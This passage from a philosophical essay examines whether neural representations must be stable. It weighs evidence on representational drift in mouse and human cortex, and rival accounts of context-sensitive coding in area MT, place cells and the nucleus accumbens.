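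Brette thinks that other behaviour does require representation and is hard to explain by feedback control alone. A cat can turn its eyes towards the source of a click lasting a tenth of a millisecond, although by then there is no sound left to guide the movement. People also perceive a sound's horizontal location as much the same despite large changes in the sound reaching their ears. He suggests thinking of the representation as a process, perhaps one that anticipates how the animal could interact with its surroundings. For him, constancy exists "at the behavioral level, not at the physiological level".

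Some process in the cat's brain must still connect the click with the eye movement, and that process has to depend on where the sound came from. A tracking theorist could accept everything Brette has observed about neurons and treat this process as the vehicle, even if it is constantly changing. Brette and the tracking theorist would then disagree mainly about whether to call the process a code, unless there is an independent reason why a vehicle has to be stable.

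## The requirement that representations be stable

The main arguments that representations must be stable come from the study of language, reasoning and memory rather than the senses. All of them are arguments for something staying the same, but they differ on what must stay the same and for how long. Neuroscientists have also found that the neurons active in a familiar task can change over a few weeks while the animal performs as well as ever, which is an unusually direct test of the requirement.

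### Strong and weak forms

In its strong form, the requirement is that the same vehicle must represent the same thing, by the same mapping, in every context and at every time. Since vehicle, content and mapping can change separately, there are several ways to weaken it. Let r be the activity of a group of neurons, and let f be the rule by which values of X produce r. Let g be the rule by which a consumer gets a value of X from r. Subscripts show that a rule belongs to a particular context c and time t. When everything is working properly, the three main forms require the following:

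- Fixed mapping (the strong form): r = f(X), with the same neurons and the same f in every context and at every time.
- Fixed readout: f can change, but a single g always gives the right value, so that g(f_c,t(X)) = X.
- Matched readout: f and g can both change, provided they change together, so that g_c,t(f_c,t(X)) = X.

A car with two fuel tanks and a needle for each illustrates the second form. If a pump moves fuel between the tanks, each needle's relation to the total changes, but a trip computer that adds the two readings still gets the total right. The third form is like a garage loading the same new calibration curve into both the gauge and the trip computer. One can also require any of these forms to hold for a lifetime, or only for as long as the consumer needs the value.

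### Using a symbol again

Suppose someone learns on Monday that a kind of mushroom is poisonous and finds one on Friday. Monday's lesson helps only if Friday's mushroom produces a state that the person's brain treats as the same as Monday's. More generally, learning attaches consequences to a state, and those consequences follow later only if the system re-identifies the state. The state therefore seems to need a stable vehicle.

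Work on brain scanning contains a similar idea. Researchers in neural mind-reading train classifiers to identify what a person is seeing from patterns of blood oxygen in the brain. In *The challenges of neural mind-reading paradigms*, Vilarroya (2013) asks what would show that such a pattern is a representation. He suggests that a pattern representing rabbits should occur whenever rabbits are involved, including when someone only imagines one, and should be stable over time. A representation, in his sense, contains the information about what makes a thing that thing. He argues that this information should not change, so its neural pattern should not change either. He calls stability "a necessary property of neural representations", though not of the blood-oxygen signal through which researchers observe them.

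The inference from unchanging information to an unchanging pattern is doubtful, because a vehicle can change while its content stays the same. A fuel gauge, for example, can show the same level after lit bars replace its needle. Vilarroya grants that the stability requirement would face a difficulty if different patterns could realise the same representation at different times.

It is also unclear what counts as the same pattern. Mace, in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* (2025), addresses philosophers who hold that vehicles are real even if their contents depend partly on our explanatory interests. Their evidence is that researchers find the same vehicle again on other days, in other brains and with other tools. Mace asks in what respect it is the same. For example, researchers can genetically modify mice so that active neurons glow green, then look for the group of cells that belongs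 to a particular memory. The vehicle might be the arrangement of these cells, their connections, or the places they send signals to. Requiring the same number of cells with exactly the same connections would be too strict, because wiring differs greatly between brains and changes from moment to moment within a single brain.

In practice, researchers *coarse-grain* the activity by averaging or smoothing it and ignoring much of the variation. Mace argues that without this they could not find a pattern again even in the same animal with the same method. She thinks coarse-graining is good scientific practice but poor support for realism about vehicles, because a coarse description might group different vehicles together or leave out details that the brain relies on. She suggests, among other criteria for sorting patterns into types, that a type should pick out a property by which the mechanism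 does its job and should help explain how the system performs the task.

"The same vehicle" has no definite meaning until we specify how coarsely to describe it. A principled way to do this is to look at which differences affect the consumer. If a downstream cell adds up its inputs, any two patterns with the same sum are the same for that cell. Mace could reply that present methods of intervening on the brain are too blunt to show which differences matter downstream. That is a serious practical difficulty, but it doesn't undermine the principle. A system re-identifies a state by responding to it in the right way, which it can do with either a fixed or a matched readout. The argument from reuse therefore doesn't support the strong form.

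### Thoughts that share parts

Anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn use this *systematicity* to argue against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple connected units. On their account, both sides accept that there are representational states, but classical theories add that these states combine the way symbols in a language do. On the classical view, the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement, which explains why people who can think one can think the other.

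*Connectionist Languages of Thought* quotes the principle that the content of a complex representation depends on the contents of its parts and how they are put together. This principle can explain systematicity only if "loves" contributes approximately the same content to the thought that John loves Mary and the thought that Mary loves John. Reasoning also requires stable content. From "Anna is taller than Ben" and "Ben is taller than Carl" we can infer that Anna is taller than Carl, but only if "taller" means the same in both premises.

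Paul Smolensky replied that networks can have parts of a looser kind. Suppose a network represents a cup with coffee by activating units for a porcelain container, a handle, hot liquid, a burnt smell, and brown liquid touching porcelain. Taking away the units that are also active for an empty cup leaves hot liquid, a burnt smell, and brown liquid touching porcelain. This remainder represents coffee *as found in a cup*. The remainder would be different for a can with coffee or a tree with coffee, since the coffee in a can is dry and the coffee on a tree is fruit. Smolensky concluded that there is no single coffee pattern that occurs in all these cases, only a family of patterns that resemble one another. He thought this was enough for thoughts to have structure, at least approximately.

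Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that Smolensky's context-dependent parts were not enough to explain systematicity. If the part that represents coffee changes with its surroundings, the fact that a network can represent a cup with coffee gives us no reason to expect that it can represent a can with coffee. They also criticised Smolensky's more formal proposal, which uses a mathematical operation to combine the patterns for the parts into a single pattern for the whole. The parts of a classical symbol can have effects because they are present whenever the symbol is, but the parts of Smolensky's combined patterns need not be present. Smolensky later claimed to have solved the problem in principle with patterns that encode classical tree structures. Fodor rejected that claim in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued): Why Smolensky's Solution Still Doesn't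 Work* (1997).

The first objection is a good one if the coffee patterns have nothing in common that the rest of the network can use. But suppose that in each context c the pattern is

v_c = k + d_c,

where k is common to all contexts and d_c varies. If a consumer gives each unit a weight, and these weights add up to 1 on k and to 0 on every d_c, then it responds to coffee in the same way in a cup and in a can. The part then makes the same contribution everywhere, although the pattern as a whole is never the same twice. A burnt smell could play the role of k for cups and cans, but not for trees, because coffee fruit has not been roasted. For trees the network would need some other common feature, or a consumer that also takes context into account. Whether a given network has either of these is an empirical question, and Fodor and McLaughlin were right that a family resemblance doesn't guarantee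 it. Their second objection concerns which parts can be causes. Even a perfectly stable part would face it.

The argument from systematicity supports sameness of content across the thoughts a person can combine at any one time, but it doesn't require the same vehicle to persist over time. Suppose one pattern represents Mary in all of a person's thoughts in May, but a different pattern has replaced it in all of them by June. The person can still think the same thoughts and draw the same inferences. Trouble arises if the new pattern replaces the old one in thoughts about Mary loving John but not in thoughts about John loving Mary.

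### Carrying a value through time

Memory requires representations to last over time. Randy Gallistel, whose views on neural codes Brette criticises, and Adam Philip King argue this in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009). One of their main examples is the desert ant, which wanders in search of food and then runs straight back to its nest. To do this without following a trail, it has to keep a running total of how far it has gone in each direction.

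Suppose an ant walks 40 metres north from its nest and then 30 metres east. While it walks east, some internal state has to store the northward distance. If that state changed so that the steering system later read it as 20 metres, the ant would run 30 metres west and 20 metres south, and end up 20 metres north of its nest.

Gallistel and King conclude that brains need physical symbols that a mechanism can write, keep and later read, as a computer does with its memory. They doubt that changes in the strength of connections between neurons, the usual candidate for the basis of memory, could do this job. One can accept their account of the job without sharing this doubt. The value that the system reads out must be the value that it put in, so

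g_read(f_write(x)) = x.

Stability doesn't require the same physical state to last throughout. The electrical charges in an ordinary computer's working memory leak away in a fraction of a second, so the machine continually reads and rewrites them. The operating system also moves data and updates its record of where they are.

The argument is therefore compatible with a matched readout, but it requires more of the readout than the argument from reuse does, because the readout must track changes to values that nothing has used in the meantime. If an animal learns something in January and needs it in March, either the stored state must change along with the code, or the animal must still be able to read January's code.

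### A standard for error

If a mapping can change, it might seem that no representation could ever be mistaken. When a fox triggers someone's *dog* state, we could always say that the mapping had changed and that the state meant *fox* at that moment. This would be the disjunction problem again, with the disjuncts applying at different times. To count an occurrence of the state as an error, we need a standard that does not depend on that occurrence.

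But the standard can change over time. In many countries, clocks go forward an hour in spring, so seven o'clock corresponds to a different position of the sun. A clock that nobody has changed is then an hour slow, because everyone else now uses a different rule. In the brain, a state's consumer can set the standard in a similar way. If the rule the consumer relies on has developed through success at some task, a state that leads the consumer to the wrong value of X is an error, even if the rule was different a month ago. The argument excludes mappings that change on each occasion to fit whatever happened, but not a mapping that changes over weeks.

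### What changes when neurons drift

In representational drift, the neurons that respond to a thing, or the way they respond, gradually change while the task and the behaviour stay the same. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* distinguishes four ways of measuring it. Researchers may look for a decline in the similarity of firing rates across days, a shift in a neuron's preferred stimulus, or neurons that join and leave the active group. They may also train a decoder on one day's activity and test it on later days. The first three measures bear on the fixed-mapping form of the requirement, while only the decoder measure tests a fixed readout.

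Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, followed neurons in five mice for about a month. The mice had already mastered a T-shaped maze in virtual reality, where white or black walls at the start determined whether turning left or right would be rewarded. On a given day, about 29% of active neurons carried information about which kind of trial it was, but only about 2% of the neurons tracked for long enough carried it every day. About 7% had a consistent relation to the mouse's behaviour over intervals of 10 to 20 days. Very few neurons switched their preference from one kind of trial to the other. Losing or gaining a preference was much more common.

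The mice needed this part of the brain to perform the task. In a separate group, suppressing it with light reduced correct choices from about 85% to just above chance. The mice do not seem to have relied mainly on the stable minority of neurons. Those neurons were most informative at the end of the trial, as the mouse turned, but suppressing activity in the second half of the trial had no significant effect, while suppressing it in the first half greatly impaired performance. For most of the trial, the *least* consistent neurons carried more information. A decoder trained on one day stayed above chance for more than a week, but it got worse as the interval grew. Driscoll and colleagues think that better decoding would probably need a readout that changes along with the neurons.

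The changes were more severe in the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, recorded 379 neurons in six mice over 32 days. Only 2.8% of them responded stably to the test odours. The strength of responses in one half of a day's trials explained 94% of the variation in the other half, but responses on the first day explained only 8% of the variation a month later. In one analysis, the accuracy of a classifier using neural activity from the first fifth of a second after a sniff fell from 74% to 33%, compared with 25% for guessing.

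In a further experiment, Schoonover and colleagues paired one odour with an electric shock. The mice kept retreating from it throughout the tests, yet the neural response to it drifted about as fast as the responses to neutral odours. Smelling an odour every day slowed the drift by more than half, but the drift sped up again once daily exposure stopped.

Schoonover and colleagues reason that if activity in the piriform cortex were the basis for identifying odours, it would have to vary little over an animal's life. Since it varies a great deal, the piriform cortex may not be what ultimately determines an odour's identity. It might instead be a scratch pad that learns quickly and overwrites itself, with a more stable area handling long-term storage. This neuroscientific argument takes the stability requirement as a premise. *Wider Than the Sky*, by contrast, treats the same drift as evidence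 against the idea that brains map the world at all, and as a flexible strategy suited to the unpredictable way odours reach the nose.

The human evidence is less direct. Roth and Merriam (2023), in *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time*, analysed brain scans of eight people who each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs in 30 to 40 sessions over a year. They modelled how each small region of V1 responded to the edges in a picture, then tested each session's model on the other sessions. The models' predictions were worse when the sessions were further apart. The cause was a slow change in each region's average response, which rose in some regions and fell in others. When Roth and Merriam subtracted that average, the decline in prediction disappeared. They also used the models to simulate how all of V1 would respond to 100 images, and found that the differences between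 the responses to different images stayed the same even as the response to each image changed.

### Drift depends on what the neurons represent

Other studies have found considerable stability. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* found that responses to odours in the bulb, which supplies the piriform cortex, were relatively stable over months. *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* reports that neurons in the prefrontal cortex kept their tuning to positions in a maze for up to several weeks, even when the rule about where to find the reward was reversed. A small, lasting core of these neurons might carry enough information for other brain areas to decode the animal's choice.

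Stability can differ among representations within a single brain area. In *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex*, Franco and Goard (2024) recorded 4,701 neurons over five days while six mice chose between left and right in two virtual mazes. The activity represented the maze and the trial's outcome more stably than the direction chosen. In *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, Marks and Goard (2021) found that a single neuron in mouse V1 could keep its tuning to simple patterns while its responses to natural scenes changed. This counts against treating stability as a mark of representation, because the same neuron would meet the criterion with one set of stimuli and fail it with another.

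### Stable structure in a changing population

One explanation of how behaviour survives drift is that the changes cancel out at the level of the population. If a consumer adds up the neurons' activity with weights w, and drift changes the activity from r to r + d, the total stays the same whenever

w · d = 0.

Theorists call the changes that meet this condition the *null space* of the readout. It can be very large. With 100 neurons and one weighted sum, activity can change in 99 independent directions without affecting the sum. The adapting neurons in Gutierrez and Denève's model keep their decoder's output unchanged in the same way, but here the change lasts for weeks rather than seconds.

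A large population can reduce the effect of drift even when some of the drift falls outside the null space. Suppose each neuron's activity changes every day by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others. After 25 days, a typical neuron has moved by √25 = 5, but the average of 100 neurons has moved by only 5/√100 = 0.5. A consumer that relies on the average therefore has a tenth of the error of one that relies on a single neuron, but its error still grows. It will reach 1 after 100 days and eventually be too large for the task.

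The parietal data fit a mixed picture of this kind. Rule and colleagues (*Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, 2020) used recordings from the maze experiment to examine whether the drift stayed in a null space. They found that the drift interfered with a linear readout much less than random changes would have, but part of it still steadily degraded any fixed readout.

A related proposal is that the geometry of the activity, the pattern of similarities and differences among responses, is stable. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* cites earlier work in which drift within a single region resembled a rotation, which moves every response but keeps the distances between them. Roth and Merriam's results also suggest a stable geometry, which they think could let later brain areas recover a stable percept.

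But a readout can fail even when the geometry is stable. In a simplified case with two regions of V1, suppose image A produces the responses (3, 5) and image B produces (6, 1). The distance between them is 5. If drift adds 2 to the first region and subtracts 1 from the second, A produces (5, 4) and B produces (8, 0), and the distance is still 5. A consumer that reports B whenever the first region's response is above 4 identifies both images correctly before the drift but mistakes A for B afterwards. A consumer that compared the two images with each other would make no mistake, but one that has to identify a single image must change its readout to correct for the shift. So unless consumers use only relative values, they still need a matched readout, although stable geometry makes it easier to achieve. Even this help seems to be missing in the piriform cortex, where Schoonover and colleagues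 found that the similarities among responses to their very different odours changed too.

### Readouts that keep adjusting

The other main possibility is that consumers keep learning. They then need to work out how the code has changed without being told the right answer each time. In *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, Micou and O'Leary (2026) show that this is easier for some kinds of drift than for others. The same overall change might come from small shifts in every neuron or from sudden, large jumps in a few neurons at a time. They found that an adaptive readout can use the jumps to stay more stable, and that measured drift in parietal and visual cortex does not look like an accumulation of small random steps.

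Jumps might help the consumer notice which neurons have changed. If nine of ten neurons indicate a left turn and the tenth indicates a right turn, the tenth has probably changed, and the consumer can relearn what it means from the other nine. All ten neurons could eventually change this way, one at a time, without the consumer losing track of which turn they indicate. If all ten had shifted slightly, no neuron would stand out, and the consumer would have no reliable neurons to use in correcting the others.

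This mechanism therefore needs some stability too, because most of the code has to survive from one adjustment to the next. Drift is a particular problem while a code is out of use. A mouse that hasn't met an odour for a week has had no opportunity to relearn the response to it, unless the brain replays past activity while the animal rests, which Schoonover and colleagues mention as a possibility.

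The cause of drift also matters. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* contrasts random changes in the connections between neurons with changes that experience produces. If experience drives the drift, a consumer that is affected by the same experience might change in step with it.

### Has the input stayed the same?

Some drift may come from changes in where an animal looks rather than in the mapping. To show that a mapping has changed, we have to hold X fixed, and showing an animal the same picture twice may not do that. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, tracked the eyes of 14 adults who looked freely at photographs in six sessions over about three weeks. The further apart two sessions were, the more a participant's gaze differed between them. Yuan and colleagues then dimmed the parts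 of each picture that a participant had neglected and fed the result to an artificial network loosely modelled on the visual system. The network's connections stayed fixed, but responses in all four of its main layers drifted from session to session.

The simulation shows that changes in gaze could be enough to produce something that looks like drift, but not how much of the drift in real brains comes from this source. Such changes could have contributed to the apparent drift in Roth and Merriam's study, because they lacked eye-tracking data good enough to check whether participants kept looking at the centre of the screen. Driscoll and colleagues partly guarded against this kind of problem, since their models of each neuron took account of the mouse's running and its position in the maze, and the relation between activity and behaviour still changed.

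Gaze can't explain drift in smell. A gradual change in how the mice sniffed might, but it would presumably affect all odours in a session alike. Schoonover and colleagues found that responses to familiar odours drifted less than half as fast as responses to unfamiliar ones in the same sessions. This difference also makes it unlikely that the researchers had lost track of which neuron was which. Artefacts could well account for some of the drift in vision, but probably not for most of the drift in the piriform cortex.

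### What remains of the requirement

If the neurons in these experiments represent anything, drift refutes the strong form of the requirement. A defender of the strong form can deny that these neurons represent anything. This is a reasonable hypothesis for the piriform cortex, because the olfactory bulb responds more stably and sends signals to several other areas that could identify odours instead. The denial is harder to maintain for the parietal cortex, where silencing the neurons ruins performance and the neurons that changed most carried much of the information. A part can be necessary for a task without representing anything, as a power supply is, but the only reason to deny that the parietal neurons represent anything would be a commitment to the strong form, which none of the four arguments supports.

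Drift threatens the weaker forms of the requirement less. A fixed readout does fairly well in the parietal cortex for a week or so and poorly in the piriform cortex after a month. The arguments from reuse, memory and error require only a matched readout, and the argument from systematicity also requires the match to hold across all the thoughts that share a part. In that sense, drift moves the requirement from the neurons themselves to the relation between the neurons and whatever uses them.

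The requirement may become trivial once it has moved. On any day when a population carries information about X, an experimenter can train a new decoder to extract it, so some suitable decoding rule g will nearly always exist. The matched form is substantial only if g is the rule that the animal's own consumer follows at the time. An experiment could test this by artificially reproducing patterns of activity. If the consumer has kept up with the drift, today's pattern for a left turn should bias a mouse towards the left, and last month's pattern should have a weaker effect or none. Silencing the whole area can't show whether the consumer has kept up.

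A matched readout also leaves open what the consumer itself must match. If the consumer's responses drift too, the next stage must adjust to them, and so on through the brain. In the maze, this chain ends with the mouse's body and the reward. The correct turn at white walls stays the same, so a mouse whose circuits no longer matched one another would turn the wrong way and miss the reward.

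## Ways to reconcile context sensitivity with representation

A state can still represent something when its mapping shifts, if its consumer keeps up with the shifts. But the shifts make it harder to say what the state represents in each context, and philosophers have at least six rival answers. The context might be part of the content, the vehicle might be a whole population of neurons, or the consumer might be what takes the context into account. Philosophers also disagree about whether a part of the brain changes its function between contexts or keeps a single competence, and about whether content is anything more than a convenient way for scientists to present their explanations. Two parts of the brain make good test cases because what their neurons respond to varies so much with context.

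### Area MT and the hippocampus

Textbooks describe MT, an area of the visual cortex, as a motion detector, and there is good evidence for this. Damage to MT can leave people unable to see motion, and magnetic stimulation of it can disrupt moving after-images (Madary 2013, *Placing Area MT in Context*). But the philosopher Daniel Burnston writes on the blog iCog that over 93% of MT neurons also represent coarse depth, the rough distance of an object from the viewer. Their tuning for depth is independent of their tuning for motion, and many respond to depth when nothing is moving. Most also respond to the tilt or slant of a surface. Since the same neurons respond to both motion and depth, we can't divide MT into a motion part and a depth part.

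The animal's task matters as well. Madary describes an experiment by Cohen and Newsome (2008) in which monkeys watched moving dots and had to judge their direction, choosing either between up and down or between left and right. A neuron that prefers motion towards two o'clock and one that prefers ten o'clock both support the answer "up", but they support opposite answers when the choice is between left and right. Cohen and Newsome measured how strongly the random trial-to-trial fluctuations in such pairs of neurons were correlated. This correlation changed with the task even though the dots moved in the same way, and they attributed the change to signals from elsewhere in the brain.

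Maier, Logothetis and Leopold (2007) showed a different pattern to each of a monkey's eyes. The monkey then sees one pattern at a time, and the team could control which. Earlier work had suggested that some MT neurons follow the stimulus while others follow what the animal sees. Maier and colleagues instead found individual neurons that could do either, apparently depending on small details of the patterns.

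Place cells in the hippocampus change more drastically. In a typical experiment, researchers record from these cells while a rat searches for scattered food in a round enclosure and then in a square one. In the round enclosure, each active place cell fires mainly in one region, called its place field. In the square one, some of these cells fall silent, some previously silent cells become active, and cells active in both enclosures often fire in unrelated places. Neuroscientists call this remapping. Unlike drift, it happens quickly and is largely reversible, since the first arrangement usually comes back when the rat returns to the round enclosure. Smaller changes, such as a new wall colour, may alter how strongly each cell fires without moving its place field.

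Whether remapping is context sensitivity depends on what we take X to be. If the enclosures are in different rooms, they have no places in common, so a cell with a field in each might simply represent two places. But researchers can also swap the enclosures and leave the rest of the room unchanged. A cell that fired when the rat stood at one spot in the room may then be silent when the rat stands there again.

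### Building the context into the content

We can remove the context sensitivity by treating whatever changes a response as part of what it represents, so that the mapping between response and content no longer shifts. Bechtel took this approach when he suggested that skin receptors represent "too hot" and "too cold". Madary considers a similar possibility for the visual cortex, whose activity might partly represent whether a stimulus is relevant to the animal's current goals. An MT neuron's response would then represent upward motion as evidence for the choice the monkey has to make.

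However, if we add every influence on a neuron to its content, the disjunction problem returns. A neuron that represents *moving right or near* does not misrepresent a near, stationary object, even when that object makes the monkey report rightward motion. For place cells, such a content is also too vague to guide the animal. A cell's firing might mean *the north end of the round enclosure or the south end of the square one*, but a rat looking for food needs to know which of the two places it is in.

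### Taking the population as the vehicle

A pair of neurons can preserve information that neither has on its own. Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, give an example in which two firing rates depend on two features of the world, X and Y:

n₁ = ½X + ½Y

n₂ = ½X − ½Y

Let X be the speed of motion to the right and Y how near the object is, in arbitrary units. If X is 6 and Y is 2, the neurons fire at 4 and 2. If the object comes closer, so that Y is 4, they fire at 5 and 1. Each neuron now responds differently to the same motion, but the sum of the two responses is still 6. The sum always equals X and the difference always equals Y, so a researcher who recorded from both neurons could read off motion and depth separately.

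The same approach works for place cells. Suppose cell 1 fires at the north end of the round enclosure and the south end of the square one. Cell 2 fires only at the north end of the round enclosure, and cell 3 only at the south end of the square one. Cell 1's firing is ambiguous by itself, but cells 1 and 2 firing together indicate the north end of the round enclosure, and cells 1 and 3 firing together indicate the south end of the square one. The population therefore indicates both the enclosure and the rat's location in it, so no separate signal about context is necessary.

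Burnston defends this strategy and uses it to criticise Shea, who looks for separate internal vehicles with separate contents and for causal steps between them that carry out an algorithm. In *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, Burnston calls this picture "algorithmic homuncularism". His main evidence against it is an experiment by Mante and colleagues (2013), in which two monkeys watched dots that varied in both colour and direction of motion. A cue indicated which feature to judge, and the monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. The team recorded from more than a thousand neurons in the prefrontal cortex. Most had *mixed selectivity*, responding to some combination of the motion, the colour, the cue and the monkey's upcoming choice.

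Mante and colleagues treated the population's activity at each moment as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, then looked for the directions in which the point moved as each feature of the task varied. Motion and colour both moved the point whichever one the monkey was judging, but only the relevant feature moved it along the direction associated with the monkey's choice. The mechanism may be the one found in an artificial network trained on the same task. There, the cue changes the dynamics of the whole network, so a brief pulse of irrelevant information disturbs its state without bringing it closer to a decision.

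Shea fits this experiment into his theory by positing one vehicle for the cue, another that varies along two dimensions for motion and colour, and a transition to the choice. Burnston thinks this division is arbitrary because the same cells respond to all of these, so we could just as well posit separate vehicles for motion and colour, or a single vehicle with three dimensions. He also thinks that dividing the process into stages doesn't help. Every state of the population has a position along every one of these directions, so there is no moment when the brain represents the inputs but not yet the choice. Shea replies that combining the cue and the input would hide how the system performs the task. Burnston answers that this shows only that a description in stages is useful.

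Burnston is right that the experiment gives us no reason to assign motion to one group of cells and colour to another. His point about time is less convincing. The population starts near the middle of the choice direction before any decision has begun, and a position in the middle need not represent a choice. Shea could also accept directions in the space of activity as vehicles, which wouldn't require separate groups of cells and would bring his view close to Burnston's. Burnston proposes that a system has distinct vehicles for several contents if changes in each have distinct effects on how the system's activity unfolds, and these effects together allow it to perform its task.

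A second example supports him more directly. On one model of how monkeys choose between rewards, some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex represent the value of each option, and others then compute the value of the one chosen. Hunt and colleagues (2015) found that activity across the whole population rises faster when the options are valuable. Once they took this into account, the value of the chosen option no longer helped to explain any cell's firing. The apparent representation of chosen value therefore seems to have been a by-product of the population's dynamics. The values of the individual options still helped to explain the responses, so the result doesn't undermine all of the model's proposed representations.

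Hacohen and Vishne think the population strategy conflicts with the principle that to represent X is to represent *only* X, because a single population that carries both motion and colour is one vehicle with two contents. They compare this to someone who is legally married to one person in country A and to another in country B, which is possible only because each country's law applies separately. Biological functions don't separate contents in this way, they argue, because both functions occur together in nature. Only researchers select one and set the other aside, so the contents depend partly on researchers' interests.

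One can avoid this conclusion by treating the sum and the difference of the two neurons' rates as separate vehicles, instead of treating the pair of neurons as one vehicle. A downstream cell that adds the rates follows only motion, and a cell that subtracts one from the other follows only depth, regardless of what researchers are interested in. Hacohen and Vishne consider downstream effects, but object that nothing in nature justifies looking at one effect without the other. But we don't need to ignore either effect, because the population can represent motion for one consumer and depth for another. This reply assumes that the brain contains both kinds of consumer, which we can't learn from an analysis of the population alone.

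### Letting the consumer supply the context

On the consumer-based views of Millikan and Bechtel, the same burst of activity in MT can guide a judgement of direction of motion in one task and of depth in another, because other parts of the brain use it differently. Its content is determinate in each task, and errors are possible because a consumer might apply the rule for depth when it should apply the rule for motion.

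Burnston writes on iCog that if MT represents motion at one moment and depth at the next, other areas must interact with it differently at those moments. He points to research on how one signal might carry several kinds of information at once in different dynamic properties, much as one cable can carry several telephone calls. A consumer could then pick out depth from an MT signal without first needing information about the monkey's task.

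Unlike the others, this strategy needs evidence that something downstream adjusts to the context. Recording from MT can't provide that, though it can show that the information is there. Human motion after-effects suggest that consumers sometimes fail to adjust even when the neurons provide enough information. With place cells, adjusting is easier in one respect, because the set of active cells already identifies the enclosure. But the consumer still has to learn what each new arrangement means. A rat that finds food by the north wall of the round enclosure can't use the same connections from the same cells to find the north wall of the square one.

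### Changing functions or a constant competence?

Burnston's best-known proposal is contextualism, the view that a brain area's function varies with context. In his dissertation, *Perceptual Context and the Nature of Neural Function*, he defends it against absolutism, the view that each brain area has one function and performs it in every context. In his post on iCog, he says we should describe MT's function with a list. MT represents motion in one range of contexts, coarse depth in another, and the tilt and slant of surfaces in a third. Researchers can add to the list as they study new contexts. Since MT's function is to represent something, what it represents also varies with context.

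Absolutists worry that a list like this explains little and predicts nothing about new cases. Burnston replies that the list still distinguishes one area from another. V4, another visual area, also responds to some kinds of motion and depth, but in different contexts, and unlike MT it can represent how part of an object bulges towards the viewer. Researchers can also start from the hypothesis that in a new context the area will do one of the things on its list. They may then find that it does, that it contributes nothing, or that they need to add an entry.

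Absolutists could instead look for a single computation that MT performs on every kind of input. Burnston argues that the computations general enough to cover everything MT does apply to almost every brain area, so they don't explain what is special about MT. More specific models each cover only part of what MT does. For example, a model of how MT handles moving patterns doesn't predict how it will respond to depth. This is a reasonable objection to existing models, though it doesn't rule out a better model.

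Barack (2024) argues in *Context and Neural Function* that both sides overlook the difference between having a function and performing it. When a monkey looks at a still scene, MT can't signal the direction of motion, but it still has that function. Barack says that MT has the *competence* to signal both motion and depth in every context, and that context determines which it signals. A competence needs a basis, which could be evolution, development, learning, or the way the brain organises itself for a task. Constant failure to signal something is evidence against a competence to signal it. MT always fails to signal touch, for example, so it isn't competent to signal touch.

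Burnston had already answered a version of this idea. He holds that we want to explain what MT contributes to perception and behaviour, which depends on what it is doing at the time. Barack replies that neuroscientists want to explain more than single episodes. Their generalisations cover many occasions, including some on which MT fails, so they need to attribute functions that it has even when it isn't performing them. This seems right, and it is useful for accounts of misrepresentation, because MT can fail to perform a function only if it still has that function.

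The nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain, is a harder case for Barack. Reynolds and Berridge (2008) injected rats' accumbens with a drug that disrupts excitatory signals, then observed the rats in either quiet, home-like surroundings or noisy ones. At many sites in the middle of the region, the same intervention produced eating and drinking in the quiet setting and fearful behaviour in the noisy one. The claim that such a site is competent in every context to produce both desire and its opposite seems either contradictory or empty.

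Barack solves this by adding a condition to the competence. The site is competent to produce desire *in quiet surroundings* and dread *in noisy surroundings*, and it has both competences wherever the rat is. Similarly, a piston that is burning fuel to speed up a truck is still competent to compress air and slow the truck when the driver brakes.

With the conditions included, this description looks a lot like one of Burnston's lists. The main remaining difference is whether a part keeps a function while it isn't performing it. If the function merely depends on the setting, it should return with the setting, without new learning. If something has removed the competence, as Barack says a severed connection could, a change of setting won't restore it. By this test, Barack's account fits place cells better than Burnston's does. A cell's old field returns when the rat goes back to a familiar enclosure,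 so something in the hippocampus must have kept the arrangement in the meantime. In an unfamiliar enclosure, there is no earlier arrangement to restore. Barack would have to say either that the cell acquires a new competence there, or that it always had a very general one, such as marking some place or other.

Recordings from the auditory cortex of awake mice provide better evidence for a constant competence. Researchers played rapid random sequences of chords, each lasting a fiftieth of a second, and repeated the same sequences on different days. One part of their model of each neuron described which pitches drove it and with what delay. The other part described how the neuron's response to a tone depended on other tones close in time and pitch. On average, a tone weakened the response to a later tone of similar pitch and strengthened the response to a simultaneous tone of very different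 pitch.

Neurons' sensitivity to this acoustic context was about as stable as their preferences for particular pitches. When the researchers compared the context part of a neuron's model across days, the correlation was typically between 0.8 and 1, and some of the recordings were three weeks apart. For 49 of the 69 neurons or small groups of neurons they followed, they couldn't distinguish the trend over time from no change. This evidence is limited because the mice were listening passively and the method can follow a neuron only while it is responding, so it would miss one that fell silent for a week.

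In symbols, the response R to a tone X in a context C was

R = F(X, C),

and F stayed roughly the same from day to day. The response to the tone alone varied from moment to moment, but the rule by which it varied did not. This favours Barack's view most directly, because the neuron keeps one competence and its performance depends on the surrounding sounds. It also makes the consumer's job easier, since a consumer that receives information about those sounds can learn one rule for using it and keep that rule. The study doesn't show that any consumer does this. Nor does it refute Burnston, whose list can consist of perfectly stable entries, but it gives us no reason to say that these neurons change their function whenever another tone plays.

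### Content as a gloss

Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* would avoid most of this dispute. She is a realist about vehicles, which scientists identify by their causal roles in a computation. On her view, the theory proper specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the structures and steps that compute it, and how its states vary with things in the animal's normal environment. This is enough to explain why the animal succeeds or fails. She assigns content to a *gloss*, which connects the computation to the ability we wanted to understand, such as seeing where things are.

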